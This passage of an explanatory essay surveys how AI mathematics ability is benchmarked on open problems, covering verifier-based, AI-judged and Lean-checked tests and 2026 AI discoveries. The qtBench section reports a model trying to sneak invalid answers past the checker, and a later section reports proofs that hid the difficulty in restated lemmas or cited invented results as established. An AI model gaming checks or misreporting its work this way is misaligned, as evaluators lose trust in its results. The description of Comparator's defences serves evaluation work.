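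Epoch AI also revised its significance ratings. It had described the pilot as a preregistration of how interesting each problem was, so that nobody could play down a solution afterwards. In July, four months after GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI removed it because in hindsight it was not notable enough. It had removed another problem in March for similar reasons, and that problem also has an AI-generated solution. Both decisions may well have been right, but preregistration was supposed to prevent such revisions in hindsight.

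Litt warns that record-breaking problems can be judged only in retrospect, because a new record may come from a new idea or from more computing power. Whether any of the solutions contains new theory is a separate question.

### One-sided checking

A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, for which a disproof would suit the benchmark but a proof would not. Neither benchmark could therefore have graded Alpöge's proof with Claude in November.

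Most research results have this problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of the results were general proofs.

AI's successes so far don't seem to be concentrated in checkable problems. Epoch AI worried that AI might be unusually good at these problems, in which case the benchmark would exaggerate its ability elsewhere. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300, compared with a quarter for problems that people solved over the past decade. Counterexamples are only a stand-in for checkable problems.

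One-sided checking also means that some of the benchmark's problems have no acceptable answer. The object a problem asks for may not exist, or it may be too large for the verifier. Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, but kept some on which they disagree. In September it removed one because it no longer trusted that a small enough counterexample existed. It roughly estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable as posed.

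That makes any success rate ambiguous. Of 50 problems, between 30 and 45 would be solvable. If AI had solved 15, its score would be 30%, but it would have solved between a third and a half of the solvable problems. If it had solved 30, that could be anywhere from two-thirds of the solvable problems to all of them, so, as Litt says, nobody will know when the benchmark is finished.

### When passing the check is not enough

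For some questions, a computer can check an answer that still misses the point of the question. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a set of 29 open problems. Most of them ask for a simple rule that explains a family of polynomials.

Dyck paths provide a solved example. A Dyck path of size 3 is a staircase across a 3 × 3 grid, from the bottom left corner to the top right, that never dips below the diagonal. There are five such paths. A calculation in algebra produces the polynomial 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³, whose coefficients also add up to five. The coefficient of *q*ᵏ is the number of paths with *k* whole squares between the path and the diagonal: one path has none, two have one, one has two and one has three. The same rule works for every size.

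A program can check a proposed rule on small sizes, but a rule that assigns values arbitrarily in the right quantities would also pass, without explaining anything. Cainelli and colleagues found no formal definition of a "natural" rule that would exclude such cheats. Instead, they limit the length of the code, rerun it with the objects in a different order, and then have an AI judge read it. In a trial with 102 artificial submissions, half of them cheats, the judge classified every one correctly. An expert still has to review any submission that passes these checks.

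GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem, produced no answer that passed both the program and the judge. It often gave up on solving a problem and tried to get an invalid answer past the checker instead. OpenAI's internal models returned proposals for 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these genuine and at least four cheats. OpenAI used its own harness for those runs, so the difference between zero and ten can't be attributed to better models alone.

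### Replacing the program with AI judges

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that a program can check the answer. It contains 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Models answer with ordinary written proofs, and four AI evaluators judge each answer independently. Models can therefore attempt problems that need a general proof, such as Goldbach's 1742 conjecture, and receive credit for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail verifier cannot give.

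GPT-6 Astra had the highest average solve rate, 14.0%, and no other model exceeded about 7%. Partial results were much more common. On average across evaluators, 84% of Astra's answers either solved the problem or made progress beyond a routine special case.

The drawback is that the score now depends on the evaluator. Two evaluators credited Astra with nine solutions, another with 13 and the fourth with 15. All four were also among the seven models being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol credited both OpenAI models with more solutions than any other evaluator did, and each of the other five models with fewer. It may be better at spotting real errors, or it may favour arguments that resemble its own. Without reference solutions or expert review, we cannot tell which from the scores.

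*FrontierMath Erdős* requires proofs in Lean, so it doesn't depend on judges. But Bloom sees a reason to keep tests that don't require Lean. In many areas, he says, writing an argument formally is much harder than finding it, so a model could make a discovery and still fail a test that accepts only Lean.

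## Testing with open problems that need a formal proof

A test that accepts only Lean proofs can use almost any conjecture, because nobody has to understand a solution to grade it. That would help with the AI-generated proofs on the Erdős website that no expert has vouched for. Liam Price has obtained solutions to several Erdős problems from ChatGPT, but he says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he does not know enough mathematics to verify them. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI generated, checked and wrote up, and says of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". If the paper came with a Lean proof, anyone could confirm the theorem as stated in Lean without reading the rest.

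Lean also removes a limit of checking by example, which can settle a conjecture in only one direction. A model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture still has an acceptable answer. The only conjectures without one are those that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

### What the checker confirms

A proof can be free of errors and still not prove the conjecture, for instance because it proves an easier theorem under the same name. FrontierMath Erdős therefore uses Comparator, a program from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Comparator first checks that the model's submission states the same theorem as the organisers' statement of the conjecture. The wording must match exactly, and so must every definition it depends on. If the definitions could differ, a submission could redefine "prime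 number" to make the conjecture trivial.

Comparator then checks which axioms the proof uses. A submission may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so it cannot declare the conjecture to be an axiom. The same rule excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. Finally, Comparator rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, because a submission can switch off the kernel's check during compilation. The model works in a separate sealed environment, and only the text of its proof leaves it, so tampering with its own copy of Lean would not affect the result.

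The organisers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox around it. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be exceedingly rare.

A proof can pass the check without being new. On Christmas morning 2025, Price's friend Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof of Erdős #333, believing it was the first proof of an unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had found by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Comparator would still have accepted a correct Lean version of Barreto's proof. It also cannot check whether a formal statement faithfully expresses the original problem.

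### Nine of 353 Erdős statements

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of this kind, run at Google DeepMind. The test used all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of conjectures written in Lean.

The AlphaProof Nexus system starts from a Lean file that contains the conjecture with "sorry" in place of a proof. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file, compile it, read Lean's error messages and try again. The full version of the system adds AlphaProof, a program trained to prove Olympiad-level theorems in Lean, which tries to fill individual gaps. It also adds a pool of partial proofs that the copies share. Lean doesn't show how close a partial proof is to success, so a cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search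 favours those ranked highly.

The full system proved or disproved nine statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes the money spent on the other 344, so the real cost per solution was much higher. The nine statements belong to only seven problems, because Formal Conjectures splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

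Even so, 9 out of 353 is easier to interpret than the result of Aletheia's earlier search through 700 Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating that search's 13 successes as a proof-success rate, because they include solutions Aletheia found in the literature as well as new ones. They add that the website labelled the 700 problems open, but nobody had separately established that they were. The Lean test counts only proofs, though its list of problems still depends on which ones volunteers happened to formalise.

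Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of failures. The best partial proofs often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. Other attempts relied on lemmas that the system had invented but described as established results. Lean caught these automatically, whereas First Proof's referees found the same fault in ChatGPT's solutions after hours of expert reading.

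After the main run, the team tried a basic version, with neither AlphaProof nor the shared pool, on the nine solved statements, and it solved them all. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder statements and about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The successes therefore seem to come mostly from the language model and Lean's feedback. The team didn't run the basic version on the other 344 statements, so it might have solved some that the full system missed.

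### OEIS Open

The same team tested AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of sequences such as the primes. Gemini selected the conjectures and translated them into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the sequence's first few terms. It then proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproven.

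*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested ordinary commercial models on the same 492 conjectures, giving them little more than a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost per solution was similar, at $10 or less for the three models and roughly $10 for AlphaProof Nexus.

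Adamczewski takes this as evidence for simple harnesses. It may be, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better models could account for much of the difference. His own experiments partly support him, since neither a more elaborate harness nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the scores on a random subset of 100 conjectures.

The choice of checker made little difference. Adamczewski first checked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with an older program, SafeVerify, and later rechecked them with Comparator. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

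Models resolved more conjectures with larger budgets, but with diminishing returns. Across the runs, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share resolved by about ten percentage points. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of the 100 conjectures in the subset and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43.

A 2013 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun gives an idea of the level of these problems. It concerns the remainders when the numbers 2 − 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3, 16 − 4 and so on are divided by a fixed number *n*. Sun conjectured that fewer than 2(*p* − 1) terms are always enough for every possible remainder to appear, where *p* is the *n*th prime. Claude Fable 5 disproved this for $56 with the counterexample *n* = 550,172. For this *n*, the remainder 63,945 does not appear before term 17,135,927, and Sun's limit is at most 17,135,926.

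Probably few mathematicians had tried to find that counterexample. Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures in the set, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence cites no literature. Gemini was also instructed to leave out famous problems. OEIS Open is therefore a good way to compare models, but resolving 30% of it is little evidence that a model can solve problems that specialists have worked on for decades.

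### Choosing problems that matter

Bloom similarly objected to using his own website as a benchmark. The Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone has put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that had been forgotten until the website revived them, and straightforward modifications of known techniques were enough to solve them. Sutherland told Scientific American that most are isolated problems whose solutions need not have wider implications.

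According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Bloom compiled a list of the ten best Erdős problems because he had seen colleagues dismiss them all as amusing novelties after reading about the easy ones. He considers AI's solutions to #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183 a watershed, because those problems were famous and had already led to many papers and partial results.

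For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 65 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then. He set no upper limit on difficulty. One of the 68 is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is that 4/*n* is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1 for every whole number *n* greater than 2.

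Where a problem contained several questions, Bloom took the one closest to the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest. This choice can matter a lot, as in Problem #138, which concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*). This is the shortest length at which a list of consecutive whole numbers must contain *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour, however the list is coloured with two colours. AlphaProof Nexus had proved that the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit. Bloom's version requires a proof that *W*(*k*) eventually outgrows every exponential function, which is a much stronger claim.

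The selection reflects his taste as well as Erdős's. Seven conjectures are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. One new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

### Two solutions, then five

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could use Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of papers up to 2022, but not the internet. GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none of the conjectures.

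GPT-6 Astra was run with a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the team calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The team later disqualified a disproof of #1 because it had cost $405. The other 65 attempts failed even with nearly twice the planned budget.

The team then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various harness settings. These attempts do not count towards its score of 3%, but across all attempts the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

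| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours however close its finite parts are to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
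| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers involve many more than log *n* different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree on *k* points | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction *α* from 1 up to 2, some two-colourable pattern can be avoided by networks with up to about *n*^*α* links, but no more | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

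All this cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per conjecture resolved. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more resolves more conjectures, which is true of #548 and #571. But the team also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five at each, and every attempt failed. A few more tries with the same model would probably not have helped with most of this list.

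### How Problem 1 fell

Erdős called #1 "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n positive integers can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. For example, the set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and their sums are all different. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8.

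If there are *n* numbers and the largest is *N*, the 2ⁿ subsets must have 2ⁿ different sums, all between 0 and *nN*, so *N* must be at least about 2ⁿ/*n*. Erdős and Leo Moser raised this lower bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*. Erdős believed that *N* could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. With the powers of 2, *N* is half of 2ⁿ. In the best construction before 2026, by Tom Bohman, *N* is about 0.22 times 2ⁿ.

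GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fixed fraction exists. For any fraction, however small, and any large enough *n*, some set of *n* numbers with the required property has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs ever larger square arrays of fractions, whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns these arrays into such sets of whole numbers. It does not establish how large *n* has to be, although Bloom thinks a little more work would supply this. The exact answer to Erdős's question is still unknown, but it lies between the Erdős–Moser limit and the new construction.

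Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He describes his explanations of all five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers. Lean confirmed at once that the proofs were correct, but people still have to work out what they contain. For example, the formal theorem for #74 is only that a network needs at most three colours if its finite parts are close enough to needing two. Its proof also appears to show how close is enough, which is not part of the formal statement.

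The proof of #548 was easier to understand. A tree is a connected network without loops, and the conjecture, from 1962, is that any network with enough links contains every tree of a given size. The proof puts the network's *n* points in a random order and uses the average number of links at the first point, which is 2*m*/*n* if the network has *m* links. By induction, if some tree on *k* points is missing, this average is at most *k* − 2, so *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of the five and expects it to take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

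The model's four proofs of #126 appear to contain three different arguments, so it was not just retrieving one stored argument, at least on this problem. The strongest of the three shows that at least about √*n* primes occur, far more than the conjecture required.

### What a Lean requirement leaves out

A short proof on paper can become very long in Lean. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library, Mathlib, but the Lean version had to prove it. A model that found an equally good argument during the benchmark would also have had to prove that theorem in Lean, within a $300 budget. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that, for this reason, their scores may greatly underestimate mathematical ability.

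Mathlib also limits which problems the test can include, because someone must be able to state the conjecture with its definitions or short additions to them. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their successes cluster in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is mature. But Quanta Magazine reports that number theory and combinatorics have also been more accessible than other fields to language models in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to Mathlib. Still, AlphaProof Nexus solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been open for about 15 years.

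Formalising proofs is getting easier. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that translated all seven target theorems of two research papers into Lean without gaps. The theorems cover four Erdős problems, including #1196, which Price had solved with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. But the harness started from finished proofs, in fields that suit Lean. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October had a complete Lean proof at the time. A test that accepted only Lean proofs would have given the rest no credit in the form they were released.

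Partial progress also gets no credit. A model that had lowered Bohman's 0.22 to 0.1 would have had a publishable result but scored zero on #1. A proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, would also score zero, though mathematicians would often regard such a proof as a final answer. Unfinished Lean proofs can still be useful outside a benchmark. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus could concentrate on the gaps because Lean had already checked everything else.

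### Seventeen of the 68

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark page of Adamczewski and Bloom's project. These include the five that GPT-6 Astra solved. In October, OpenAI released solutions to many of the 17 at once, produced by an unreleased model.

A quarter of the list had therefore been solved within about two months of a test in which the best model scored 3%. Larger budgets probably don't explain the difference. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, a range that includes the benchmark's $300. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, so an elaborate harness is also an unlikely explanation. The remaining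 explanations are a stronger model and the freedom to find a proof before formalising it. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the unreleased model under the benchmark's rules.

Published solutions will eventually enter the training text of new models. This had not affected any score by late October, because no model tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The solved conjectures will still be somewhat useful, since a new model that fails on one that an older model resolved is presumably weaker in at least that respect.

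The drawback of this correction is that a model trained on text up to November would face at most 51 conjectures, probably the harder ones. The two that GPT-6 Astra solved are among those removed, so it would score zero on the reduced list.

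## Judging by the discoveries AI has already made

One real discovery is enough to show that a model has an ability, whatever it scores on a benchmark. Even if GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the reduced list, it would still have settled two of Erdős's conjectures. A low score may only mean that the budget was too small or that the model couldn't put a good argument into Lean. Luck doesn't plausibly explain a discovery either, because a long proof that survives checking by specialists or by Lean can't be guessed the way a number can.

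Benchmark scores can be a very poor guide to what AI has already discovered. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, even though an internal version of Astra had already produced ten major results, including solutions to two of the problems (#146 and #183) that Bloom considers a watershed.

Famous problems also have a history of attempted solutions, which is evidence of their difficulty that newly written test questions lack. OpenAI (2026) quotes Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, who believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem.

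But one discovery shows only that AI can do research mathematics in at least one case. Tao states the general claim with blanks to fill in: some AI tools, at some expense and with some supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. A mathematician who wants to know whether AI is likely to solve her own problem needs to know how often the tools succeed at that kind of task in her field, and with how much expense and supervision.

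### The main discoveries of 2026

| Date | Result | How it was found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An unreleased OpenAI model, run on a collection of Erdős problems |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
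| 8 September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under a smooth force | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model, with staff directing them |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model, mostly as one agent with one prompt |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude |
| 23 November | Proof of VP ≠ VNP | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
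| 24 November | Two results on linear programming | OpenAI |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the exponent for the best arrangements does too. For infinitely many values of *n*, the OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

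OpenAI's staff chose the collection of Erdős problems, and outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the proof. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture is that if such a map scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Alpöge disproved it with an Anthropic model. The model was Claude Fable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This famous problem has a generator-verifier gap. A counterexample is hard to find but easy to check, because it consists of explicit polynomials and a computer can do the algebra.

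Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists the ten August results. One is the first example of a non-sofic group, meaning a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Another gives new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised them in Lean.

Within a day of that announcement, Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. He thought that the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five. The dates in the table therefore show when somebody tried a problem and succeeded, and a model may have been able to solve it for some time before that. Alpöge had an advantage over OpenAI because he knew that an AI system could solve all ten problems. A month earlier, the computer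 scientist Henry Yuen, who did not know this, had given GPT-5.5 one of the five, on repeated quantum games, and it had made little progress.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity *u* of a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is an external force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. According to statements A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no external force, moves smoothly forever. According to statements C and D, the smooth motion breaks down for some smooth start and some smooth force. A and C concern fluid in infinite space, while B and D concern motion that repeats periodically in space.

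OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. This resolves the official problem, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without a force. Scientific American describes forcing as an often-ignored piece of the prize problem. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

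OpenAI's staff steered the work considerably. They first assigned groups of agents (copies of the model that use tools and exchange messages) to every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. About 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents produced the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

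The human share of the work is harder to estimate for the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they could say what was new in the proof.

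VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It means, roughly, that no formula-like procedure can compute a matrix's permanent (the determinant without its minus signs) using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

OpenAI's first result is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges always connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

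### The October release

The October release is the most informative part of the record because OpenAI reported how many problems it tried. The model received about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts cover 372 of them, a success rate of 9.3% if any kind of progress counts as success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234 problems, the rate is about 6%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which hardly changes either rate. If OpenAI withheld any results, the true success rate is higher.

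The 6% rate is notable because some of the problems were among the best known in their fields. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights three results. The first is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The second is a proof that randomness does not help programs with very little memory (L = BPL). The third is a method for multiplying *n*-digit numbers in roughly *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps, which breaks a barrier of about *n* log *n* that had stood since the 1960s. For any number that a computer could store, the new method reduces the number of steps by less than one part in a billion. The results are important for theory, but Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them.

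In number theory, the model showed that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8. These zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, so the result excludes them from a quarter of that region. Before October, nobody had excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, their real parts are all exactly 1/2. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. Within seven weeks, Alpöge's proof had made the result obsolete for the zeta function.

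OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, from which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000. This average covers the successes. If each failure cost about the same, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Failures may well have cost more, since a model that finds a proof can stop early. Even $17,000 is comparable to the $10,000 per solved conjecture in the main FrontierMath Erdős run.

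OpenAI did not let outsiders use the model, and it published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI said it had followed the guidelines of an advisory group of mathematicians, with one exception. The group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI refused, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for science.

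### Nine per cent or 45%

Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The choice of problems alone could produce a gap this large, so the gap does not show that the model had become worse.

The tests in Lean show how large the effect can be. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each resolved more than 40% of a sample of the OEIS conjectures but none of Bloom's 68, even though they had a larger budget per problem on Bloom's list.

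A mixture of problems would have the same effect. If 500 of the 4,000 problems were as tractable as those behind the 45% figure, the model would have solved 225 of them and needed only 147 of the other 3,500, about 4%, to reach 372. This split is invented, but it shows that one model could produce both rates without any change in ability. A larger list is also likely to contain more problems that are far out of reach, because there are only so many promising ones.

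The two rates may also reflect different budgets per problem and different definitions of success. A higher budget or a looser definition would raise a rate, and the 9.3% counts partial progress. Neither figure should therefore be read as a general rate at which AI solves open problems.

### Tao's four criticisms

Tao complains that most evidence about AI in mathematics comes from uncontrolled conditions. In his congress essay, based on a July lecture, he writes that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He made these criticisms before the largest releases, so he could not have written them with those in mind.

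The October release largely meets the criticism about unreported failures, because its figure of 4,000 replaced earlier guesswork. In April, Tao had described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", as Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI's announcement in May mentioned a collection of Erdős problems without giving its size. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many. Willison (2026) noticed the omission at once. A user of a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%.

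The release only partly addresses the criticism about costs, since the average leaves out the failures. It is still clearer than the August announcement, which gave a figure of roughly $2,000 for the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions. Willison took this as the cost per problem and thezvi took it as the total, so their readings differ by a factor of ten.

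OpenAI's September announcement was better in this one respect, because it gave the total output for all attempted problems, including the unsolved ones, as about 300 billion tokens. Willison estimates that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, at least 6,500 times the estimated cost of an average October result. The two kinds of discovery are therefore very different evidence of what an ordinary mathematician could get from a model.

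The October results look strongest in how little human guidance they needed. OpenAI says most came from one prompt to one agent, which excludes the kind of steering that went into Navier–Stokes. The zeta function result is an acknowledged exception to this standard procedure. Even a single prompt can contain a hint, such as whether a conjecture is true or which method to try, and outsiders can check this only for the ten results whose prompts OpenAI published. People also chose the 4,000 problems, though that matters less when the list is so long.

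The release does not resolve the criticism about contamination. These were open problems, so the model can't have copied complete published solutions unless somebody had overlooked them. But readers still need to know which steps were already in the literature, and the manuscripts don't show this reliably. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found the citations in its proof "often irrelevant and confusing". OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

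The Navier–Stokes result raised a further worry, that an AI discovery might draw on unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same problem with language models, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. The magazine also reported, however, that OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

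OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it is unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Parts of a solution might therefore reach a model through its users even when no solution has been published. First Proof's second batch had terms against this, but mathematicians who use commercial models in everyday research often have no such agreement.

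### Counting from the mathematicians' side

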